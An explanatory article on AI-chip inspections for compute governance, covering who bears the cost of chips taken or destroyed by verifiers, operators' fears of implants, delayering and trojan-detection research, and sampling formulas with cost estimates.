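# Paying data-centre operators for AI chips taken in inspections, and whether to destroy or resell the chips

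## Why would a verifier take chips out of a data centre?

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of these chips or more, running for weeks or months. Because training needs so much specialised hardware, several researchers have proposed that governments check compliance with AI rules through the chips. Under some of these proposals, inspectors would pick chips at random and examine them for signs of cheating, in some cases away from the data centre, and the most thorough examination would ruin the chip.

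The operator is the company or state body that owns the chips and runs the data centre, and the verifier is the government or international body that checks whether the operator follows the agreed rules. Technical papers often call the operator the "Prover", because it has to prove its compliance. The verifier might be a national regulator overseeing domestic companies, or one state checking another under a treaty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the operator would gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier can then rely on a high chance of discovering violations, which takes far fewer resources than making every violation impossible.

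One reason to inspect hardware is that an outsider can see little of what it is used for. Shavit points out that training a model for a socially useful purpose takes the same chips as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and data. Uranium enrichment posed a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer in another configuration, material for a bomb. States responded with the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the job of inspecting. Shavit also counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide in 2023 that could make chips at the necessary precision, so a group of governments could plausibly track each chip from the factory onwards.

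### The inspection, step by step

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, stores a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model held in the chip's memory at random moments. The operator keeps a record of every training run, including its data and settings. If the verifier finds a fingerprint on a chip, the operator must produce the record of the run that matches it. The two sides then re-run parts of that training on a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of computers that both accept, so that the verifier never sees the raw data.

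If chips could reliably report these logs over a network, verifiers wouldn't need to inspect the chips in person. Shavit thinks remote reports might deter most operators, but expects a state or other well-resourced cheater to get around them, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide from a later inspector, so verifiers inspect chips physically to look for that damage.

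The inspection process begins with a chip registry, a list of serial numbers and owners. Governments would build the list by monitoring factories and keeping an unbroken record of who held each chip, and when, until it reached its final owner. Owners would then report resales and damaged chips. The verifier draws serial numbers from this list at random. It can leave most chips unchecked because one incriminating chip is enough to expose a forbidden training run.

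The inspector can then visit the sampled chips or have the operator ship them to a neutral site. A visit makes sense if one building holds many of them. Shipping is practical because the chips generally sit in servers that staff can remove easily, and the operator can first take out sensitive parts such as storage drives. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer shipping because it keeps foreign inspectors out of their buildings. Central sites also save labour. Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year relies on the chips coming to the inspector. Removal can therefore suit both sides, as long as the chips come back in good condition.

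The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one drawn from the registry. A match shows that the operator has supplied the chip the verifier asked for and has not secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the stored fingerprints and, finally, checks the logging system for physical tampering, especially with the mechanism that stops the chip from running unapproved firmware.

Other proposals keep the chips where they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes "tampering detection inspections", in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by identifier and the operator gives them access to those chips in the data centre or warehouse, often at short notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) combines chip identifiers and activity logs with checks on the hardware, and cites the IAEA's tamper-evident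 seals on nuclear material as the main precedent. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires the operator to switch the chips off if no check gives enough assurance, and inspectors or approved devices then confirm that they stay off.

### Random return requests

The most concrete plan for moving chips comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers divert chips through third countries. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, send foreign owners surprise requests for particular chips.

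BIS would set up a registry of chip serial numbers and owners, then pick serial numbers from it at random. The owner of a selected chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The check relies mainly on this deadline, because an owner who had let the chip go to another country would struggle to get it back in time. Staff there would compare the serial number and other identifiers with export and inventory records and return the chip if everything matched. A late chip, a missing chip or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

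The staff would need secure storage and some training, because an owner could attach the right serial number to the wrong chip or send a replica. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China that prosecutors say involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

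They argue that owners would hardly notice the burden. Data centres already replace chips that fail, and a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend owners substitutes from a reserve stock while their own chips were away. The comparison with failures is a fair guide to the labour of swapping a chip, but not to the cost of permanently losing a working one, because in this scheme every honest owner gets the chip back.

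### What the law provides in December 2026

No government or treaty body yet takes random samples of AI chips out of data centres. BIS does inspect exported chips on site, and requires one group of approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald call the return request novel, meaning export authorities do not use it.

The closest thing to a new law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to enter the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer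 to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would not cover chips inside the United States. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described layperson, quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to do this. The text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of about four mechanisms the department may choose from. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a cheat could prepare for them. Such audits happen at the chip owner's own site.

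NVIDIA has meanwhile announced measures of its own, which also leave the chips with their owners. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software collects operating data from the servers and, on NVIDIA's two newest chip generations, confirms cryptographically that the parts are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. It also plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery, but it has disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

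### From reading a label to destroying the chip

Whether a chip can go back into service depends on how closely the inspector examines it. None of the proposals ranks its checks by how much they damage the chip, so the order below is an inference from what each check physically involves. The entries on scanning and opening chips draw on general laboratory practice, since nobody has tested such inspections on AI chips for a treaty.

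| Check | What it can reveal | State of the chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the serial number | Which chip this appears to be | Unharmed |
| Cryptographic attestation | Whether the chip holds a genuine secret key and, on some designs, runs approved firmware | Unharmed |
| External scanning, for example by X-ray | Added parts or reworked connections inside the closed package | Normally usable |
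| Opening the package | Probe marks or alterations on the exposed silicon | Possibly working, with its seals broken |
| Delayering | The circuit itself | Destroyed |

Serial numbers are the weakest evidence, because a forger can copy them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen and confirming the result by attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a key the manufacturer built into it. Attestation is reliable only if nobody has extracted the key or altered the circuits around it. External scanning can partly check this without damaging the chip.

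Opening a chip's package is a borderline case. A careful laboratory may be able to expose the silicon and leave it working. But Shavit wants chips to have tamper-evident packaging, and an inspector who breaks it removes the evidence the next inspector would look for. A trusted party would have to reseal the chip, or its registry entry would have to show that it had been opened.

Delayering is for cases where the verifier trusts the state less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a state that colludes with its own chip designers, factories and data centres. A chip from such a state might contain a deliberate flaw even if its serial number and key are genuine. To find the flaw, a laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each layer, usually with a scanning electron microscope. Engineers then reconstruct the circuit from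 the images and compare it with the maker's declared design. The semiconductor industry already uses these techniques to study failures and settle patent disputes.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide, so examining one is slow. Baker and colleagues describe a faster method, in which the laboratory takes one copy of the chip for each layer, strips each copy to a different depth, and images them all at once. This ruins more chips, up to 100 for a chip with 100 layers, plus the repeat samples needed to remove noise. The laboratory could reduce the work by examining only the parts that matter for security.

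Researchers disagree about how much certainty this provides. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that even subtle malicious circuits may show up under limited delayering. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, cites a demonstrated attack that alters only the chemical impurities in the silicon. The attack adds no components and is almost impossible to see with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore classes any chip that a party did not make domestically as "always untrusted, even if inspected". If Cankaya is right, a verifier could destroy many chips and still lack the assurance it wanted.

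The verifier can also choose where to take the sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors testing a small number of randomly selected new chips against the intended design. If inspectors took these chips at the factory, operators would not lose money because they would not own the chips yet. But this test cannot show what an operator did to a chip after delivery. To check that, the verifier has to sample from working data centres.

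### The chip that cannot go back

Delayering destroys a chip. A chip that inspectors have only opened, or kept for some days out of its owner's sight, may still work, but the owner may not want it back for fear of an implant, a hidden change that lets someone else spy on the chip or disable it. In either case, an operator that has broken no rule loses an expensive chip. Either the operator, the verifier, the governments behind the verifier or the chip's maker must bear that loss. If the chip still works, someone must also decide whether to sell it second-hand, add it to a pool of spares or destroy it.

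The verification literature has barely discussed this. Avellar and Grunewald assume that a compliant chip is returned to the data centre, and their reserve stock only replaces it while it is away. Shavit's inspection ends with the search for tampering and has no step for returning the chip. Shavit lists the scheme's running costs as pauses for logging, the storage of training records and the computing needed to check them, but does not include lost chips. Baker and colleagues come closest, counting the destruction of extra chips among the expenses of fast delayering, but they do not discuss who should pay for it.

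Cankaya's paper does not discuss payment either, and under its design the question would mostly not arise. The design relies on guards, cameras and monitored cabling, with devices on the network links that record fingerprints of the data going in and out, so inspectors would not need "deep inspection of silicon". The parts that might go to a laboratory for destructive tests are simple optical components such as fibre splitters, which Cankaya wants to be hot-swappable so that staff can replace them while the system keeps running. Cankaya also expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

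## Why might an operator refuse to take an inspected chip back?

An operator that gets a chip back from an inspection has to decide whether to reconnect it to a system that holds its models and its customers' data. Other people have had the chip for some days, and if they worked for a rival state, the operator cannot rule out that they added an implant, changed the firmware or copied the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity.

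The operator can reasonably refuse without any evidence of tampering, because the chip is worth far less than what it could expose. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. If a successful break-in would cost the operator $1 billion, scrapping the chip is cheaper than reinstalling it when the operator puts the chance of a harmful implant above 3 in 100,000. Few security teams could promise a lower chance for a chip that a rival's laboratory had handled.

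The verifier loses confidence in the chip too. A clean result describes the chip on the day of the inspection, and the operator regains unlimited physical access once the chip is returned. Steps that would reassure the operator can also spoil the verifier's evidence. Opening the package to look for an implant breaks the seal that the next inspector would check, and reinstalling the firmware may, deliberately or not, remove the logging software that the verifier relies on.

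### What the operator has to fear

States have secretly put implants in equipment that others use. In 2014 journalists published a 2010 document by a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which described how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyers. In 1984 the NSA shipped electronic equipment from the US embassy in Moscow back to the United States, X-rayed it and found Soviet implants in 16 electric typewriters. For years, the implants had been passing on what embassy staff typed.

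Those victims had no particular reason to suspect the equipment, whereas an operator knows which chip was inspected, how long it was away and who had it. That makes the chip easier to check, but it also means that the operator's security team can't claim to have overlooked it.

Suspicion alone has already affected the chip trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, the regulator published no proof of one, and no foreign inspector had handled the chips after the sale. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports.

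Leftover data is a fairly small worry for the operator, because an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off and the operator can remove storage drives before shipping. A copied key is a bigger worry, because whoever holds it could pass off another device as the operator's chip. Altered firmware is also a concern because it runs beneath the software the operator controls. Inspectors would find it very hard to rebuild a finished chip's circuits in a few days. They could more plausibly change the package or circuit board around it, or return a different chip.

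How much these risks worry an operator depends on who the verifier is. A domestic regulator can already demand records, enter premises and impose fines, so it would gain little from putting an implant in a chip. In many countries, the operator could also take the regulator to court. If the regulator's laboratory followed published rules and accepted liability for damage, taking a chip back would be much like taking back a server from a repair firm. Some operators might still hesitate because their foreign customers trust the regulator less.

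A rival state that inspects a chip has both the motive and the means to tamper with it. The return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose are an intermediate case, because an owner in Malaysia, for example, would hand its chip to US diplomats. That owner has already accepted some exposure by relying on a US-designed chip, but the handover would give US officials access to a chip they knew belonged to it.

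An international body might ease the problem, since Baker and colleagues expect operators to trust a third party more readily not to steal information or compromise equipment. They add that it could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The office could also staff its chip laboratory this way, though the operator would still have to rely on people it did not choose.

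### Can an examination find an implant?

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best public test of whether laboratories can find hidden changes in a chip. In 2023, researchers there and at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy examined four chips from manufacturing generations labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with more tightly packed circuits. The team had the chips' design files. It could not alter the finished chips, so it made 40 small changes to the design files and then tried to find where the files and the chips differed, without knowing what to look for or where.

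The team prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers. Software then compared the images with the plans, one "standard cell" at a time. Standard cells are the small ready-made logic blocks that designers combine to build a chip. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

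That is a good result for those chips, but AI chips are much harder to examine. The H100 was already several generations past 28 nanometres and contains about 80 billion transistors. At the Bochum false-alarm rate, a chip with one billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms for analysts to check. Even on the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust could hide a row of cells. The researchers expected progress from better microscopes, cleaner rooms and machine learning.

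Better images may not be enough to catch every change to a chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the chips themselves. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to cancel out noise, then measured how alike the types looked. With this method they found all the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But on all four chips, some pairs of cells that do different jobs looked the same or nearly the same. Three of the chips had pairs that matched perfectly by the team's measure, and the 28-nanometre chip had the most, with five.

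Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes largely from the set of cells available to chip designers. Imaging that reveals chemical differences in the silicon might distinguish some of the lookalikes, but they expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. They recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the ambiguous cells, which they say would make the chips only slightly larger or slower. This could help with future AI chips, but not with those already installed in data centres.

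Both studies concern changes made before or during manufacture, so they are more relevant to the verifier's fear that a state has colluded with its own chipmakers than to the operator's fear of what happened during an inspection. They matter to the operator mainly if it suspects that the inspectors returned a different chip. A state with access to an advanced factory might be able to make a convincing substitute, but the substitute would also need the original's secret key to pass attestation.

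### Why the surest test cannot clear the chip it examines

To photograph the lowest layers of a chip, a laboratory has to grind or etch away whatever covers them. Dorschel and colleagues describe gentler methods, such as X-ray tomography and infrared imaging, but these either need a particle accelerator as their source or cannot show enough detail. The most thorough examination therefore destroys the chip, so an operator that sends a returned chip for it cannot use that chip again, even if the result is clean.

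If the same people handled a whole batch of chips, the operator can destructively test a few at random and draw conclusions about the rest. However, *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a factory could alter only some of the chips in a batch, so a few clean samples do not clear the others. A laboratory could likewise alter only some of the chips it returns after inspection.

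Suppose inspectors return 100 chips, and the operator takes apart 10 at random to look for implants. If the examination never misses an implant and 20 of the 100 chips carry one, the operator has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip carries an implant, the chance is 10%. A spy needs only one way into the system and would probably alter only one chip. The operator would then most likely destroy ten working chips and still have good reason to doubt the other 90.

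### Ways to keep the chip in service

The simplest remedy is to check the chip on site, without it ever leaving the operator's sight. Nuclear inspectors have long worked under such conditions. Under START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the host escorted inspectors throughout their visit, controlled their travel, provided some of their equipment and checked the rest. Inspectors could test the equipment the host provided for sabotage. Baker and colleagues point to these escorts as a way to reassure operators about AI inspectors.

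In a data centre, the operator's own technician could remove the chip and hold it up for the inspector to read the serial number. The operator's computer could relay the inspector's attestation request and the chip's signed reply, so none of the inspector's devices would touch the chip. A portable X-ray machine would take more negotiation, because the operator would want to examine it and the verifier would then worry that the operator had tampered with it.

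These visits protect the chip but bring foreign inspectors into the building, which is why Shavit expected security-conscious operators to prefer shipping. An operator could reduce the security risk by bringing the sampled chips to a room at the edge of the site, away from the working servers. Inspectors could not delayer chips there, because delayering requires a laboratory and destroys the chip.

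If the chip has to travel, both sides can share custody of it. Each would put its own seal on the container, and staff from both would watch the chip from the server rack to the laboratory bench and back. The IAEA relies heavily on seals and checks about 25,000 of them a year. Baker and colleagues describe a similar division of control for trusted clusters, in which the verifier runs the computers while the operator controls what leaves the building, including anything staff carry out. An inspection laboratory could work the same way.

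Seals are weaker against a state with an advanced intelligence service than against a thief. Cankaya considers seals and cameras a useful extra layer, but doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state has not tampered with unguarded hardware. Joint custody would therefore depend on people watching the chips continuously. That is expensive for a single $30,000 chip but more reasonable for a truckload, so a verifier using this method would want to collect many sampled chips at once.

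An operator can X-ray a chip before handing it over, keep the image secret and compare it with a second scan when the chip returns. X-rays revealed the parts added to the Moscow typewriters. They could also reveal reworked connections or a different circuit board, but they would miss changed firmware and very fine changes in the silicon. The verifier can also keep its own scan and use it at the next inspection to check for changes the operator has made since. This remedy adds the most assurance for the least money of any, provided that both sides agree beforehand not to open the package.

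The operator can wipe the chip's firmware, install a clean copy from the manufacturer and use attestation to check that the chip is running that copy. This deals with the crudest tampering, but Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware could hide itself, because firmware takes part in its own checking. They suggest that a verifier may have to delayer and scan the memory that holds the firmware to be sure, which brings back the original problem. Manufacturers also burn some firmware into the chip, where nobody can replace it.

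These security features also have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues list cases in which individual researchers on small budgets defeated the hardware protections of leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware. Some products, such as iPhones, are now much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. But an operator that fears tampering by a state, which has more resources than those researchers, would have little reason to treat a successful attestation as final.

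Copied keys have a more direct remedy, which is for the manufacturer or the keeper of the chip registry to revoke them. Revoking a key makes the copy useless, but it also stops the original from working. If the manufacturer built the key permanently into the hardware, the chip can still compute, but the operator can no longer prove which chip it is. The verifier would then have to track it by weaker evidence, such as its serial number.

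An operator that cannot rule out an implant in a returned chip can still use it where an implant would do little damage, for example to run models that anyone can download or to process public data. It would have to keep the chip on a separate network. AI chips usually sit in servers of several chips and constantly exchange data with other chips, so one suspect chip could put the others at risk. The operator would therefore need enough returned chips to fill whole servers, and a small operator might never collect that many. A company that uses all its chips to train one advanced model may have no low-risk work for them. Selling the chip would pass the risk to a later buyer.

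For routine checks between rivals, the best of these options is an escorted check on site, with scans before and after if the chip must be moved. Fresh firmware is worth installing in either case. Even with these measures, an operator would not reinstall a chip that a rival's laboratory had opened in private.

### Choosing at random between identical devices

Specialists in nuclear disarmament have worked on a similar problem. Inspectors may want to measure a warhead with an electronic instrument, but the host fears that an instrument from the inspectors will record secrets, and the inspectors fear that one from the host will give false readings. One answer is for one side to build several identical instruments and the other to choose at random which one to use near the warhead and which ones to take apart. The builder does not know in advance which instruments will be taken apart, so it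 cannot alter one without risking discovery.

The same reasoning applies to replacement chips. Suppose the verifier offers the operator two sealed, identical chips for each one it takes, and the operator installs one and dismantles the other. If the verifier has altered one of the two, it has an equal chance of getting the implant into the data centre and of being exposed. If it offers ten chips and the operator dismantles nine, the chance of getting the implant in falls to 10%. Altering more than one chip is worse for the verifier, because the operator is then certain to dismantle at least one altered chip.

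Even odds may be enough to deter a government that would suffer badly from being caught. The method is better suited to simple, cheap instruments than to AI chips. It works only if dismantling a chip reveals the implant, which the imaging experiments do not guarantee for modern chips, and it destroys at least one new accelerator for every one it clears. The operator could instead buy a new accelerator through its usual supplier. It would have no more reason to distrust the replacement than any other chip it had bought, but somebody would have to pay for it.

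Random choice also cannot show that the original chip is safe to take back. The method relies on copies that are interchangeable until someone chooses between them, but the operator wants back the particular chip it sent away.

### Designs that leave the accelerator closed

Some researchers would avoid the problem by checking the data that passes between chips. In Cankaya's design, passive optical splitters copy the traffic of a group of servers to a recording device that belongs to the verifier. The device sends out only fingerprints of the data, and the operator keeps the data itself. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random. The operator brings the matching data into a secure room on its own site, where each side's computers check it and release only an agreed result.

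The secure room still needs accelerators to repeat the operator's calculations, and the verifier may not trust them. Cankaya proposes giving the accelerator the inputs but not the operator's declared answer. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts then compares the accelerator's answer with the operator's. A compromised accelerator cannot copy an answer it has never received, so the verifier can use an ordinary chip without taking it apart. The only parts that both sides must trust are the splitters and similar optical parts, which contain no electronics that could hide an implant. Cankaya adds that nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

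Random checks can set a limit on cheating without covering everything. If 300 randomly chosen pieces of work all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, whatever the size of the data centre.

The design leaves several things unchecked:

- It does not detect data centres that the operator has never declared. The verifier would still need a chip registry and some way to confirm where the chips are.
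- It sees traffic at the boundary of a group of servers, not the calculations inside it. This suits a group that answers users' questions. Training spreads over many more machines, so the verifier would have to monitor a much larger group or sample very fast internal connections.
- Data could escape by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines, and the operator would need shielding or jamming to close them.
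- It does not establish whether an accelerator contains an implant that could harm its owner.

Cankaya's design is also still a draft that assumes a secure installation, and nobody has yet tested the whole system against a determined opponent.

Baker and colleagues consider a wider range of devices that sit outside the chip, including power meters as well as network monitors. These create their own trust problem, because the operator has to let the verifier's equipment into its data centre. To reassure the operator, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design, supervise its manufacture, limit what each device can transmit and take apart a random sample. Destroying sensors is much easier to accept than destroying AI chips, because a basic sensor is far cheaper. However, Baker and colleagues estimate that for small margins of error a verifier might need one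 device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

Even with such a system, a verifier would need to confirm the registry by reading serial numbers and requesting attestation. The verifier can do this at the rack, under escort, which gives the operator little reason to reject the chips afterwards. If a check suggested tampering, the verifier would still want to examine the chip in a laboratory.

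## How many chips would be taken, and what share of a fleet is that?

An operator may have to write off every chip that goes to a rival's laboratory, so the cost of inspections depends first on how many chips the verifier takes. A single check requires fairly few. A verifier that examines about 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of catching an operator that has tampered with 1% of its fleet, whether that fleet has 100,000 chips or ten million. A large company would hardly notice the loss, but a small one could lose more than 5% of its hardware. The verifier would need many more chips to catch rarer tampering or smaller training runs.

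No government has set a sample size for AI chips. The figures below are calculated from the formulas given, except for estimates credited to a named source. The calculations use an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, which is what Baker and colleagues use for an H100. Real prices vary with the chip's model and age.

### The sampling rule

Call a chip "bad" if examining it would expose the operator. Depending on the agreement, that could mean that someone has altered its logging system, that it holds a fingerprint from a forbidden training run, or that the operator has secretly sold it and can't produce it. Let q be the share of bad chips in the fleet. A chip picked at random is good with probability 1 − q, so the chance that n chips are all good is (1 − q)^n. The verifier wants that chance to be no higher than 1 − p, where p is the probability of finding at least one bad chip. Solving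 for n gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If the operator has altered 1% of its chips (q = 1%), the verifier needs to take 299 chips for a 95% chance (p = 95%) of getting at least one altered chip. These are worth about $9 million and make up 0.3% of a fleet of 100,000. If the operator has altered only one chip in a thousand, the verifier needs 2,995 chips for the same chance, which is 3% of the fleet, or about $90 million. For a 95% chance, the number of chips needed is roughly three divided by q.

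A verifier can take fewer chips if it accepts lower confidence. If 1% of chips are bad, taking 69 gives the verifier a 50% chance of finding at least one, 230 gives it 90%, and 459 gives it 99%. A verifier that expects to inspect again soon may not need 95% confidence each time.

The rule holds only if the examination never misses a bad chip. A laboratory with the Bochum team's miss rate, three in 40, would need to examine 323 chips instead of 299. A laboratory that missed half of all bad chips would need to examine 598.

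The verifier also has to decide how often to draw a sample. Taking 299 chips every month would remove nearly 3,600 chips a year, worth about $108 million, from the fleet of 100,000. But if bad chips stay bad, the verifier can spread one sample over the year and take about 25 chips a month. It would then have a 95% chance of catching the operator by the end of the year, but only about a 22% chance in any one month.

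### What this means for small operators

Fleet size barely affects the sample size, for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one. The sample for a small fleet can be slightly smaller than the formula gives, because the verifier doesn't put each chip back before drawing the next. The table shows the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a bad chip, with this correction included.

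| Chips in the fleet | Sample if 1% are bad | Share of fleet | Sample if 0.1% are bad | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% | 950 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 290 | 5.8% | 2,253 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% | 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 million | 299 | 0.003% | 2,994 | 0.03% |

An operator with 5,000 chips would therefore lose nearly 6% of them, about 20 times the share that an operator with 100,000 would lose. A fleet of 100,000 is no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware, dates the first data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s to September 2024. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since.

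A 1% standard would be hard to justify for a small fleet. One per cent of 5,000 chips is 50 chips, which could not train one of the most advanced models in any reasonable time. A verifier worried about training would care about the number of bad chips rather than their share of the fleet.

Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of catching any operator that has misused 1,000 chips. They would need to take 298 chips from a fleet of 100,000, but only 14, worth about $420,000, from a fleet of 5,000, where 1,000 chips are a fifth of the total. Both operators would lose about 0.3% of their chips. An operator with fewer than 1,000 chips could not misuse that many alone.

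That rule would leave a gap if several small operators pooled their chips. Shavit worries that a government might force its companies to do this, with each contributing too few chips to stand out. He proposes treating all operators as one and sampling from their combined stock. If a verifier drew 299 chips from a registry of one million, an operator with 5,000 would lose one or two on average. This method spreads the loss fairly but gives weak evidence about any one operator.

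Most chips drawn this way would come from very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The company that loses a chip may not be the one that trains the model. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a verifier checking either of them would mostly take chips that belong to their suppliers.

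### Sampling for a forbidden training run

Shavit's 2023 formula works out q from the size of the training run that the verifier wants to catch:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

Here, s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of Tm days. The run takes H operations and lasts T days, and each chip performs a operations a day, so the operator needs at least H / (aT) chips. Dividing that number by the fleet size, C, gives the minimum share of the fleet involved in the run.

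The next term accounts for chips that took part but recorded nothing useful. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips involved will save at least one over a 30-day period. The last term, Tm / T, spreads the sample over the length of the run.

One of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10^25 operations, would occupy 314 H100s for a full year, or 0.31% of a fleet of 100,000. Allowing for missing fingerprints lowers the share to 0.30%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the verifier would need to take 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month. If the verifier returned none of them, the operator would lose 0.77% of its fleet, worth about $23 million. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,000 chips a year.

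Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For a run of about 10^26 operations, Shavit's figure falls to 60 chips a year, worth $1.8 million. Destroying the inspected chips quickly becomes impractical as runs get smaller, because the verifier would have to inspect about 24,300 of the 100,000 chips every year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

For a given size of run, the sample is a roughly constant share of the fleet. Under the 10^25 rule, an operator with 1,000 chips would give up seven a year, and an operator with 100,000 would give up 771. Shavit gives no figure for 1,000 chips under the 10^26 rule, because that run would need about 4,000 H100s for a year. Under a high enough limit, small operators would therefore give up no chips.

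An operator can do little to avoid detection by changing the number of chips it uses. If it trains on half as many for twice as long, each draw is half as likely to hit one of them, but the verifier makes twice as many draws. Shavit calculates that even using a hundredth of the chips for a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of fingerprints ends up on more chips.

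However, Shavit promises to catch only runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a fingerprint from early in a forbidden run looks the same as one from a legal run that stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore suggests setting the limit at half the size that governments care about.

Shavit also estimated how many chips the verifier would have to sample each year to catch a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. He assumed a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and arrived at about 232,000, or 2.3% of the stock. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

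If none of the 232,000 chips taken each year came back, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost about $7 billion a year, many times the IAEA's regular budget of roughly half a billion dollars. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* roughly estimates that chip inspections, including the economic activity they disrupt, would cost at most about as much as the checks states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate covers rules on only the most compute-intensive AI development. It would not hold if 232,000 chips were lost each year, so it depends on returning most chips or setting a much higher limit.

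### The same calculation with the chips of 2026

The world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly since Shavit wrote. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and that about 16 million were probably running. This unit measures computing power, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and chips weaker than an H100 count as less than one. The 20 million includes chips that have since been retired, though Epoch AI expects these to make little difference.

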